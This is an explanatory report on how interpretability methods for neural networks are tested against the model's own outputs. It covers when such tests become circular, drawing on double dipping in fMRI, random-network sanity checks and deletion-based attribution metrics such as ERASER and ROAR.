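# Circularity when interpretability methods are scored against the model's own outputs

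## What does it mean to score an interpretation against the model's own outputs?

An interpretation of a neural network is a claim about how the network arrives at its output. It may be a reading of the network's internal state, a set of highlighted words, a wiring diagram or a paragraph of English. Researchers often test such a claim against the network's own behaviour. They may check whether the interpretation predicts the network's answer, or whether that answer changes when they remove the words the interpretation marks as important. The network under study is called the target model, and the reference is whatever the interpretation has to match. In these checks, the reference is the target model's output. But the interpretation also has to explain that output, and researchers have often used the output to build the interpretation, so a careless check can come close to comparing the output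 with itself.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks a language model, "What is the capital of Australia? My friend says it's Sydney." The model answers "Sydney". The correct answer is Canberra, and someone wants to know why the model got it wrong.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a stack of layers writing to a shared running total. The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In every layer, components called attention heads move information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the end of the prompt can pick up something from "Australia" or "Sydney". A second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then reworks the numbers at each position separately. Both add their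 results to what was there before. Leaving out some rescaling, the numbers after layer $\ell$ are

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total once attention has added its part. The numbers a network computes internally in this way are its activations.

After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If "Sydney" had a logit of 9.1 and "Canberra" 8.4, the logit margin between them would be 0.7, and the model would be about twice as likely to write "Sydney" as "Canberra" ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$). "The output" can mean either the chosen token or these scores. The scores are more sensitive, because the margin can change even when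 the chosen token stays the same.

Anyone with the model's weights can record every number in this computation, but the numbers are not labeled, so nobody can look up whether the model retrieved a fact about Australia or copied a word from the prompt. Interpretations are attempts to explain what the model did, and five kinds recur below.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For the Australian question, they might use a probe on a middle layer to predict which city the model is about to name.

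An attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. One way to get these scores is to delete "capital", "friend", "Sydney" and so on in turn, and record how far the logit for the answer falls each time.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that researchers say carries out a given task. For example, it might be a few attention heads that copy a city's name from the prompt to the answer.

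A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The target model writes this interpretation itself, then writes the answer with that text in its context.

A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. It might describe activations from the Australian question as "the user believes the capital is Sydney".

### Faithful and plausible

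Any of these can be convincing and wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an interpretation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give an extreme example of each. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful interpretation, but a reader would learn nothing from it. If we asked people which words they would rely on themselves and presented their answers as an account of the model, that account would be perfectly plausible but have no connection with the model.

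Jacovi and Goldberg consider the worst case to be a plausible but unfaithful interpretation that someone acts on. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an interpretation, and takes the interpretation for the model's actual reasoning. Checking that people work better with an interpretation than without it does not show that the interpretation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight was random.

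From this they conclude that human judgment of an interpretation's quality should never be used to measure faithfulness. If people could tell how the model reached its answer, they would not need the interpretation.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) provide some experimental support for the rule in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took the chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 grade-school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the removed one. Eighty people then tried to pick which of four earlier sentences a marked sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the favoured answer was right only 40% of the time.

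This result should be discounted somewhat. In the sample question, the correct choice is the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", so the test partly measures what influences the wording of the next sentence, which may not be what the arithmetic depends on. The experimenters also had to infer the model's process from changes in what it wrote, and they used that inference as the answer key to show that human readers misjudge the process.

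### When do equal outputs indicate equal reasoning?

With human judgment ruled out, researchers need something else to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests of faithfulness and identified three assumptions behind them. They presented these as the field's working definitions, without endorsing them.

The Model Assumption is that two models use the same reasoning process if and only if they make the same predictions. It implies that an interpretation method is unfaithful if it gives different interpretations of models that make the same decisions, and that an interpretation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own.

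The Prediction Assumption applies the same idea within one model. Under this assumption, the model's decisions on two similar inputs are similar if and only if the reasoning behind them is similar. Interpretations should therefore change little when both the input and the output change little.

The Linearity Assumption is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that their contributions are independent. It allows researchers to test a heat map of important words by erasing the words one group at a time.

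All three assumptions are used to infer how a model reached an output from the output itself, and all three have weaknesses. Against the Prediction Assumption, Lyu and colleagues give the example of two cat photographs that differ only in fur length. A model may label both "cat" with equal confidence while relying on body shape in one and ear shape in the other. They object to the Linearity Assumption because features can be correlated, so removing one may affect the others.

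The Model Assumption matters most for scoring against outputs, and its "if and only if" combines two claims. The first, that the same process yields the same predictions, is hard to dispute, at least for a model without randomness. The converse, that the same predictions come from the same process, is false. Lyu and colleagues give sorting algorithms as a simple counterexample, since different algorithms return identical lists through quite different steps.

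Two systems can make identical predictions and still work differently inside. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, compares two such ways of implementing addition modulo $p$ (clock arithmetic with $p$ hours) when the answer is a spread of probabilities over the $p$ possible results. A lookup table stores a separate entry for each of the $p^2$ possible sums, and each entry has $p-1$ probabilities that can vary freely, so the table can change in $p^2(p-1)$ independent ways. A shared rule uses one pattern for all sums and can change in only $p-1$ ways. With $p = 7$, that is 294 ways for the table and 6 for the rule. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a network with feedback loops to a plain chain without them. No number of trials can distinguish the two if the experimenter only sets the input and reads the output at one fixed delay.

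These constructed pairs prove that outputs can fail to settle which interpretation is right, but not that outputs usually mislead. In practice, a more ordinary problem arises first, because nobody tests a language model on every input. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a translation model with toy training data in which all the doctors are men and there are no other men. A neuron in the model pushes the Spanish translation towards the masculine article, and it could be responding either to doctors or to men. Both interpretations fit every output on those data, but only the first means that the model infers gender from a profession. Better-chosen inputs could decide between these interpretations, which they could not do for the sorting algorithms.

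If an interpretation implies a different answer from the one the model gave, it is wrong in some respect. A matching answer doesn't show that the interpretation is right, because other, incompatible interpretations may imply the same answer. Some mismatches are also to be expected, since every interpretation simplifies the model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict test eventually, and they would rather measure faithfulness by degree, for particular models and tasks or for particular regions of the input, than declare it present or absent.

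### Three things an interpretation might have to match

In the Sydney example, suppose we know that attention heads copied the city from the friend's remark, and that nothing the model had learned about Australia played a part. The grade for the interpretation "the model chose Sydney because it is Australia's largest city" then depends on the reference it is compared with.

Against the truth about the world it fails, because it implies the answer "Sydney" and the capital is Canberra. Against the model's output it passes, since "Sydney" is what the model wrote. Against the model's process it fails again, this time because the size of the city had nothing to do with it. Two rival interpretations fare differently:

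| Interpretation | Truth about the world: Canberra | Model's output: Sydney | Model's process: copied from the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| It chose the largest city | fails | passes | fails |
| It copied the friend's suggestion | fails | passes | passes |
| It recalled the capital correctly | passes | fails | fails |

Scoring against the world rewards the one interpretation that is wrong about both the model's answer and the reasons for it. Scoring against the model's output rules out that interpretation but can't distinguish between the other two. A further experiment, which also uses only the model's outputs, might distinguish them. If the model answers "Canberra" once the friend's remark is deleted, that is evidence against the largest-city interpretation.

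Work on attributions has long confused the model with the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players, which here are a model's input features. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. One version of the rule gave body mass index no credit, which is correct for a model that never received it. Another version gave it credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. The paper defends both versions. The second suits a biologist who wants to know which genes matter, and the first suits someone who wants to know why a particular model refused a loan.

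An interpretation can be "true to the model" by matching its outputs or by matching the process that produces them. In a linear model, the coefficients are practically the whole process, so an attribution that captures the input-output behaviour also captures the process. This is not guaranteed in a transformer with dozens of layers. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, warn that an interpretation can reproduce a model's output without reflecting the decision process behind it, and that conflicting interpretations can therefore get similar scores.

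Inconsistent terminology makes it easy to confuse matching a model's outputs with describing its process. Jacovi and Goldberg use "fidelity" for how well an interpretation mimics the model's decisions. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, treat fidelity and faithfulness as one property, the capacity to capture the model's true decision-making process. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input. Under that last definition, scoring against outputs needs no further justification, because the interpretation only has to be accurate about behaviour. Even so, Shanklin and colleagues show that three standard measures, all computed from the model's outputs, can rank the same two interpretations in opposite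 orders. From here on, this report uses "faithfulness" in the stronger sense of accuracy about the model's process.

### Why use the output at all?

Outside of specially built models, nobody has a trustworthy description of the process that an interpretation is supposed to describe, so interpretations can't be checked against it directly. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers instead assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. For interpretations that a model writes in words, researchers disagree about whether the usual proxies measure faithfulness or only the model's consistency with itself.

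The alternatives to scoring an interpretation against the model's own outputs are worse. Human ratings measure how plausible the interpretation seems. Gold labels, which are correct answers or evidence marked by humans, show what the model should have done, so an interpretation that has to match them can't describe the model's mistakes, which are often the reason people want an interpretation. In the United States, for example, a lender that turns down an applicant has to state the principal reasons. If the lender's model rejected the application for foolish reasons, the applicant needs to be told those reasons.

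Scoring an interpretation against the model's output also makes sense because an interpretation has to account for what the model does. Chen and colleagues tested their two kinds of attribution on a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, one after another, and recording how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when they ranked features by the attributions that credit only features the model uses. The model's output was a fair reference for this test, since an applicant who wants a loan from this lender needs to know what will change this model's prediction.

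That success came with a simple model and a question about behaviour. Most of the interpretations people now want concern language models, and the question is usually about the model's internal process, such as whether it copied an answer or recalled it, whether its written reasoning affected the answer, or whether a probe has found information the model uses. Researchers therefore need to know when agreement with a model's output counts as evidence about the process that produced it.

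## What makes such a test circular?

A pass supports an interpretation only to the extent that a faithful interpretation would pass more often than an unfaithful one. If an unfaithful interpretation would have done about as well, the pass is self-confirmation. Most tests are neither worthless nor perfect, so it helps to quantify how much evidence a pass provides.

### The value of a pass

Let $F$ stand for "the interpretation is faithful". Faithfulness really comes in degrees, but treating it as yes or no keeps the arithmetic simple. Bayes' rule then gives

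$$\frac{P(F \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{not } F \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid F)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } F)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds are even before the test, and faithful interpretations pass 95% of the time. If unfaithful interpretations pass 90% of the time, the ratio is about 1.06, and a pass raises the probability of faithfulness from 0.50 to about 0.51. If unfaithful interpretations pass 20% of the time, the ratio is 4.75 and the probability rises to about 0.83. A researcher who tries the test only on faithful interpretations will see a 95% pass rate in both cases and can't tell which of the two tests they have.

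Failing the weak test lowers the probability that an interpretation is faithful from 0.50 to 0.33, because unfaithful interpretations fail it twice as often as faithful ones (10% against 5%). So even if passing a test provides almost no support for an interpretation, the test can still be worth running to catch bad ones.

Ten passes on a weak test would bring the probability to about 0.63 if the results were independent. But an interpretation that passes for a bad reason will usually pass all ten times for the same reason, so repeating the test raises the probability by less.

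The pass rate for unfaithful interpretations also depends on which ones we consider. As the Sydney example showed, the same check can stop one wrong interpretation and let another through. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025), a Bayesian account of falsification, argues that a test is uninformative when rival hypotheses predict its result about equally well. The relevant pass rate is therefore the one for plausible rivals.

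Philosophers of statistics have a related idea called severity. As *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) defines it, a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would very probably have failed had it been false. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends that interpretability researchers likewise ask how likely their methods are to show that a proposed mechanism is absent when it is.

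### Five ways the ratio falls towards one

In the simplest case, the test is circular because the interpretation already contains the output. For example, a verbalizer might report "the model is about to answer Sydney because the user's friend suggested it", and a grader might check whether the report predicts "Sydney". The report passes because of its first half, so it would pass whatever cause the second half gave.

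A test is also circular when researchers score an interpretation with the same operation they used to derive it. For example, they might rank the words of a prompt by how far the logit falls when they delete each one, then test the ranking by deleting the top word and checking that the logit falls, which they already saw when they made the ranking.

In other cases, anyone could predict the output from the input alone. If the prompt is "Paris is the capital of", a researcher who reports finding "France" in layer 12 will match the output even without having looked at layer 12. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem when interpretations are scored against explanations written by human experts. An automated system seemed competitive with the experts at explaining what model components do in six tasks, but language models may reproduce such published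 findings from memory or by informed guessing. The usual check is a no-internals baseline, a predictor given only the visible text. If it scores as well as the interpretation, the interpretation's score is no evidence that anyone read the internals.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural features of public evaluation data that someone could use to inflate the scores of automatically written explanations.

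A fourth way to make a test circular is to select or train the interpretation on the score. Suppose researchers generate 500 wrong circuits, keep the one that best reproduces the model's answers to 20 prompts, and report its score on those same prompts. If each wrong circuit has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. The formula should use this higher rate, because it describes the whole procedure, including the search. The blog post *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) raises this as an objection to measuring evidence by likelihood ratios alone, because someone who keeps hunting for a good fit can easily find a hypothesis that makes the data look probable. Counting the search in the pass rate answers the objection for our purposes.

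Finally, the labels may depend on surface features of the output. If researchers label an answer "confident" whenever it contains the word "definitely", a probe that predicts the label very well may be detecting either confidence or just that word.

Sepsis prediction is a well-documented case of this last problem. *False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) discusses a review of 22 studies that used machine learning to predict sepsis. All but one defined sepsis by fixed rules applied to clinical measurements that were also in their datasets. A model trained this way can score almost perfectly by rediscovering the definition. For the liver and kidney scores that go into the definition, Hagmann and Riezler recovered the rules exactly, and every other measurement contributed nothing. Such a model is of little use for a patient whose defining measurements are missing.

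### Double dipping in neuroscience

Brain researchers ran into the selection problem years before interpretability researchers did. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. Researchers can't study every voxel closely, so they select the interesting ones. If they select voxels that show an effect and then measure the effect with the same data, the chance fluctuations that helped a voxel get selected also inflate the measurement. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called this "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009).

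Kriegeskorte and colleagues' main demonstration used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected voxels using all the data before dividing it into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier could apparently identify both the category of the picture and which judgment the person was making with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They then replaced the scans with random numbers and got equivalent results.

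Selecting voxels without using the test data reduced accuracy to chance, both on the random numbers and for the judgment task in the real scans. Accuracy for the picture category fell to about 75% but remained significant. The circular analysis had therefore given the same high score to a real finding and a spurious one.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). They didn't conclude that all 57 were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or may not have affected the main claim.

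In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) estimated that noise in personality scales and fMRI measurements should limit the correlation between the two to about 0.74, even if the underlying relationship were perfect. Published values often exceeded that limit, so the team asked the researchers how they had calculated the correlations. Of the 53 papers with usable replies, 28 had selected voxels because they correlated with the trait and then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

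To show how easy this is, Vul and colleagues compared ten days of temperature readings from a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange. They kept the best matches and reported an average correlation of −0.87.

Other researchers disputed how much of the inflation came from double dipping. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this mostly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, thought Vul et al. overstated their case and cast unfair suspicion on sound methods. Neither objection justifies selecting an effect and reporting its size from the same data.

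The standard remedy, selecting on one part of the data and measuring on another, only partly works for interpretability. Testing on fresh prompts will reveal when a circuit scored best in a search only by luck. But a verbalizer that repeats the model's answer will do the same on fresh prompts, and a ranking made by deleting words will still agree with a deletion test. More data can't fix these cases because the problem is the design of the test, not noise.

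### Dead salmons and random networks

Also in 2009, another group of researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. Some voxels passed by chance because the analysis tested so many without correcting for their number.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where researchers run a full analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Such systems are easy to make by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. The paper collects earlier studies in which methods including attribution, probing and circuit search gave plausible interpretations of random networks.

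These networks make it possible to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio. If the claim is that a model has learned to represent something, the claim is false of a network that has learned nothing, and the method's success there shows how easily a false claim passes. The paper turns this into a significance test. Researchers score the method on the trained network, then randomize the weights $B$ times and score the method on each random network. If $k$ of the random networks score at least as high as the trained one, then

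$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With $B = 20$ the smallest possible value is already below 0.05.

The first trial, with $B = 100$, used BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into activations. Probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. BERT's lead over the random networks widened in the later layers, so a larger experiment might have found a difference. Still, comparing the probes with guessing had made weak evidence look strong.

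A random network still receives an input, and its layers preserve some of the information in it. Another trial in the paper used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The numbers that represent the words before the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training improved the predictions, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

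Sparse autoencoders face the same difficulty. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of "features", which researchers hope match concepts the model uses. To score a feature automatically, a language model describes the texts that activate it, and the same or another model uses that description to judge where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of them. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the scores were similar for the trained and randomized models.

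Heap and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the descriptions of the random networks false. A random network preserves some of the structure of its input, and a feature that fires on one particular word may accurately describe that structure. The features did differ in kind, becoming less tied to single words in later layers of the trained models but not of the randomized ones. The score measured whether a description fit a feature, but researchers had been reading it as a sign that the feature reflected something the model had learned.

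Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. One version fixed the dictionary at random directions, and another let each direction move only slightly from its random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 when used for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour. These are average scores, so they can't go into the formula as pass rates. The autoencoders could also still learn through their other parts, so they were not wholly wrong interpretations. But if the high scores came from the learned directions, randomizing those directions should have lowered the scores by far more than 0.03.

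In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. One widely used type of autoencoder reproduced about two-thirds of the variation in the activations but recovered only 3 of the features. The features could be recovered, since another type of autoencoder found nearly all of them in the same setting.

Comparing a trained model with a random network doesn't reveal every circular test. Someone who guesses "France" from the prompt alone will match the trained model's output but not the random network's, which is gibberish. The guess would then look like insight into the trained model, and only a baseline with no access to the model's internals would show that the prompt was enough.

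### Agreement and dependence

Scoring against the model's own output is not circular in itself, because a prediction about that output can fail. If the model copied "Sydney" from the friend's remark, then changing the remark to "Melbourne" should make it answer "Melbourne". If it answers "Canberra" instead, the prediction was wrong.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a predictor that uses only the explanation, then checks whether it can reproduce the model's outputs on data not used to make the explanation. The paper says this is not circular, which seems right for a test of whether an explanation captures the model's behaviour, as opposed to the process behind it.

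Using the same data twice is not always a mistake. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2014) argues that using data to construct a hypothesis does not in itself prevent the data from supporting it. If a researcher deletes "friend" and the logit falls by 2, that observation fully supports the claim that deleting "friend" lowers the logit by 2, even though the claim came from it. The mistake is to restate the claim as "the model trusted the friend" and count the same drop as support.

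The stronger claim requires evidence that the output depends on whatever the interpretation names, so that changing that thing while holding the rest fixed changes the output. Even perfect agreement between the interpretation and the output doesn't show this. A probe might read "Sydney" from a middle layer every time the model answers "Sydney", while the later layers don't use the information it reads. For models that explain themselves, Barez and colleagues recommend testing dependence. If a model's explanation attributes its answer to a feature, removing that feature should steer the model away from that answer.

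Such a test also needs a comparison. Removing a large enough part of any network will change its answer, so removing the named feature should change the answer more than removing randomly chosen features of similar size.

Dependence can also be hard to see. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network whose input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only $A$ reproduces the output on every input, and so does one containing only $B$, so agreement with the output doesn't distinguish them. Setting $A$ to 0 in the full network doesn't change the output either, because $B$ still copies the input, and a researcher might conclude that $A$ does nothing. Setting either $A$ or $B$ to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, and only the interpretation that includes both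 units predicts both results. The interventions to try are obvious in this network, but finding ones that distinguish rival interpretations in a large model with many redundant paths is an open problem.

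## Does deleting the important words and watching the output test an attribution fairly?

The obvious way to check an attribution is to delete the highest-scoring parts of the input and see whether the output changes. This tests whether the output depends on those parts, which agreement alone can't show. But many attribution methods also work by deleting parts of the input, and a sentence with missing words is unlike the text the model learned from. A poor attribution can therefore score well because of how the test works.

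### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the deletion curve

The usual formulas for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the words that support each label. The tester first runs the model on the full input $x$ and notes which class $j$ it chooses and with what probability, $m(x)_j$. The attribution ranks the words, and the top-ranked ones form the rationale $r$. The tester then runs the model without the rationale, runs it again on the rationale alone, and calculates

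$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without the important words, and low sufficiency, because those words alone nearly restore its confidence. In the Australian example, suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and an attribution marks the friend's remark as important. If the probability falls to 0.1 without the remark, comprehensiveness is 0.5. If the remark alone gives 0.55, sufficiency is 0.05.

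Both results depend on how many words go into the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number that people had marked in each dataset. To avoid relying on one cut-off, they also deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and recorded the probability each time, which gives a deletion curve. They summarized the curve by the average drop,

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\left[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right]$$

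where $B$ is the set of cut-offs, $r_k$ contains the words up to the $k$-th cut-off, and $k=0$ means no deletion. These measures are still in use. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) ranks attribution methods by comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a close relative called log-odds, which follows the logarithm of the same probability.

All these formulas track the probability of the class the model chose, right or wrong, as a test of faithfulness should. If the tester tracked the correct answer, "Canberra", instead, deleting the friend's remark would raise the probability. Comprehensiveness would then be negative, and the attribution that found the cause of the error would score badly.

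The choice of reference changed the rankings in DeYoung and colleagues' results. On film reviews, they compared attention weights, which come from inside the model, with LIME, a method that runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Attention agreed better with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). LIME had the higher average comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129, while a random ranking of the words scored 0.058.

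LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. It may be the most faithful of the methods compared, but it also most resembles the test, because both alter the input and measure the effect on the output.

### Testing deletion with deletion

The resemblance is complete for occlusion, which scores each input by the drop in output when that input alone is removed:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

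*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives this formula for the case where "removing" an input means replacing it with a fixed value.

An OR gate outputs 1 if either of its two inputs is 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either one alone by setting it to 0 doesn't change the output. Occlusion therefore scores both inputs 0, even though nothing else could have produced the output.

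Shapley values, the credit-sharing rule from game theory, give a different answer. They average what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could be switched on. The first input switched on raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each input gets $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$. *AttributionLab* (2023), a testbed of networks with known right answers, lists four axioms for Shapley values, and two of them lead to the same result. Symmetry requires equal scores for interchangeable inputs, and completeness requires the scores to add up to the total change in output, here 1.

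Now suppose a tester deletes inputs and compares the actual drop with the sum of the deleted inputs' scores:

| Deleted | Actual drop | Drop implied by occlusion | Drop implied by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A test that deletes one input at a time uses only the first two rows. Occlusion gets a perfect result and Shapley values are off by 0.5 each time, but the test only repeats the measurements that produced the occlusion scores. If both inputs are deleted together, Shapley values do better than occlusion. A deletion curve can't show which method is better either, because each method gives the two inputs equal scores and deleting them in either order produces the same curve.

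Both attributions are valid for the OR gate. Occlusion shows that the output doesn't need either input in particular, and Shapley values divide the credit for what the two inputs do together. Deleting one input at a time isn't an independent way to choose between the two methods, because occlusion scores are computed the same way.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves a more general version of this. It measures an attribution's error as the average squared difference between the drop in output its scores imply and the actual drop, then derives which attribution has zero or minimal error for different kinds of change to the input. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input, is best when the test makes tiny changes to one input at a time. Occlusion is best when the test removes whole inputs one at a time, and Shapley values are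 best when it removes groups of inputs, with suitable weights on the groups.

The result also depends on how much weight the test gives each deletion. In the OR example, if all three rows of the table count equally, the best score for each input is one-third, rather than 0 or 0.5. The tester's choice of which kind of deletion to use largely determines which attribution scores best.

A tester can also check an attribution for completeness, which means that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as a blank image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that methods designed to satisfy completeness pass this test trivially. In the OR example, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 pass, and so do 1 and 0, or 100 and −99. Anyone could make random scores pass by adjusting them to the right total. The test can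 catch a programming error, but it provides almost no evidence about which inputs mattered.

### When the damaged input is the problem

Even a tester who avoids shared operations has to replace the deleted parts with something, and the model may react to the replacement. Subhash and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement value strongly affects the score.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be. They took a network that correctly classified 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network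 couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on such images.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image and blanks out the top-ranked fraction. The tester then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every setting to average out chance differences.

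The first test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and a deliberately reversed ranking that put the informative features last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features were gone. On real photographs, three common attribution methods, including the plain gradient, did no better than random rankings and often did worse. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of an attribution did much better than random.

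Retraining removes the unfamiliar-input problem by testing a different model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. It is harder to defend the reverse inference, that the pixels were uninformative to the original network if accuracy holds. Suppose the original network recognizes cats by their ears and an attribution correctly marks the ears. A new network trained on cats without ears can learn to use body shape, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful attribution scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues expected such redundancy and recommended testing many levels of removal, since accuracy would fall sharply once all the redundant features were gone. That would show that the data contain substitutes, but not which one the original network used.

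ROAR also changes the reference from the class the original model chose, which comprehensiveness tracks, to the correct labels. It therefore tests which pixels are informative about those labels rather than which pixels the original model used.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo exploited this gap by blurring attribution maps. The blur doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about it. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a variant intended to remove some of ROAR's biases.

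The likely reason is the shape of the removed regions. On photographs of birds, the retrained network had 71% accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed and 28% after one random rectangle of the same total area was removed, even though neither pattern depended on the model. The network can infer scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not a missing head.

Song and colleagues also construct a small case in which the worse attribution gets the better ROAR score. An image has two independent random pixels, and the label is the first pixel. One attribution map marks whichever pixel a given model is supposed to rely on, and another always marks the first pixel. The second map carries no information about the model, but it scores better because deleting the pixel it marks always removes the information about the label.

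Zhao and Aletras (2023) propose a gentler fix for text, called soft erasure, in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. It leaves every word in place and deletes part of the list of numbers that represents it. For a word with importance score $a$ between 0 and 1, the comprehensiveness version deletes each number with probability $a$, and the sufficiency version keeps each number with probability $a$. The test still uses the original model, and it now takes into account how much words differ in importance as well as how they rank.

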